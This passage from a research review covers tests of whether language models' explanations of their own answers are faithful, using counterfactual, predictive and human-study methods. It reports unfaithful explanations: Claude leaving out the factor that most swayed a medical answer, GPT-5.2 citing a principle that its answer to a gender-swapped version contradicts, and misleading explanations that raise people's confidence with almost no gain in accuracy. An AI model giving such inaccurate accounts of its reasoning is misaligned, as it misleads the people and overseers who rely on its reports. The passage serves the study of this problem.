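CE(*x*, *C*) = average of D(P(answer | changed question) ‖ P(answer | *x*)),

where the average is over the possible changes to *C*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The researchers also calculate how often the explanations present each concept as an influence on the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two measures across the concepts in a question. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly mention what matters, and negative if they mostly mention what does not.

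To apply the test to the hospital robot, a researcher would ask a language model for a route many times with the corridor door locked and many times with it unlocked. Faithful explanations should mention the door if unlocking it changes the usual choice from the lift to the corridor, and should leave out the robot's colour if changing it makes no difference.

Matton and colleagues used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, and collected 50 responses to each version of each question.

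| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The uncertainty is too large to rank the models. GPT-4o's score on the bias questions, for example, could plausibly lie between 0.24 and 0.86. The individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had a smaller effect (0.07). A doctor would probably find vital signs a sensible reason, and so would not notice the omission from reading the explanation.

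#### Predicting what the model will do next

Another test measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour in a similar case. Someone who reads "I took the lift because the corridor door was locked" should expect the model to take the corridor when the door is open. If the model takes the lift anyway, the explanation was misleading.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, served as the observers. Each one saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

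(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on this scale than those from a different model that had given the same answer. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model's decision that an outsider cannot get from the question and answer.

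Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

People may benefit less from explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. For a nurse deciding whether to rely on a robot, an explanation that adds this much confidence but almost no accuracy could be worse than none.

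#### Whether these tests suit language models

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness, many of which change the input, do not suit language models' explanations of their own answers. They give three main reasons. A model may answer differently when asked the same question twice. Its answer may also change after a trivial edit, such as removing a comma, so a changed answer does not prove that the concept mattered. And its answer may come from what it learned in training rather than from the input, in which case removing part of the input changes nothing.

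The first objection is weaker against tests that measure this randomness. Matton and colleagues compared distributions over 50 responses instead of single answers. Mayne and colleagues estimated that one model's inconsistency would limit even a perfect observer to a score of 77.8%. The actual score was 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

The objection about trivial changes is more serious, because rewriting a question to change one concept usually changes its wording too. Mayne and colleagues avoid artificial rewriting by drawing both cases from real data, but a model could still react to small differences in the text. Testers could add a control that changes the wording but not the meaning, and count only effects larger than the control's.

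The point about training partly supports the tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if a model attributes its answer to a fact but gives the same answer without that fact, this is evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

Some researchers propose judging self-explanations by whether people can act on them. They do not treat this as a substitute for faithfulness, since nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reached its decision. This suits planning well when a formal model of the task exists, because a program can then check the arguments regardless of how the language model produced them. Using an explanation to predict the language model's next choice still requires testing whether the explanation is faithful.

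None of these tests of self-explanations used planning tasks. Matton and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, Mayne and colleagues used choices between two answers, and Hong and Roth used follow-up questions. Chen and colleagues' study of trust used a language model's plans, but people wrote the explanations. Planning tasks would make such tests easier to control, because a conventional planner can check whether a change to the task, such as unlocking the corridor door, alters the best route.
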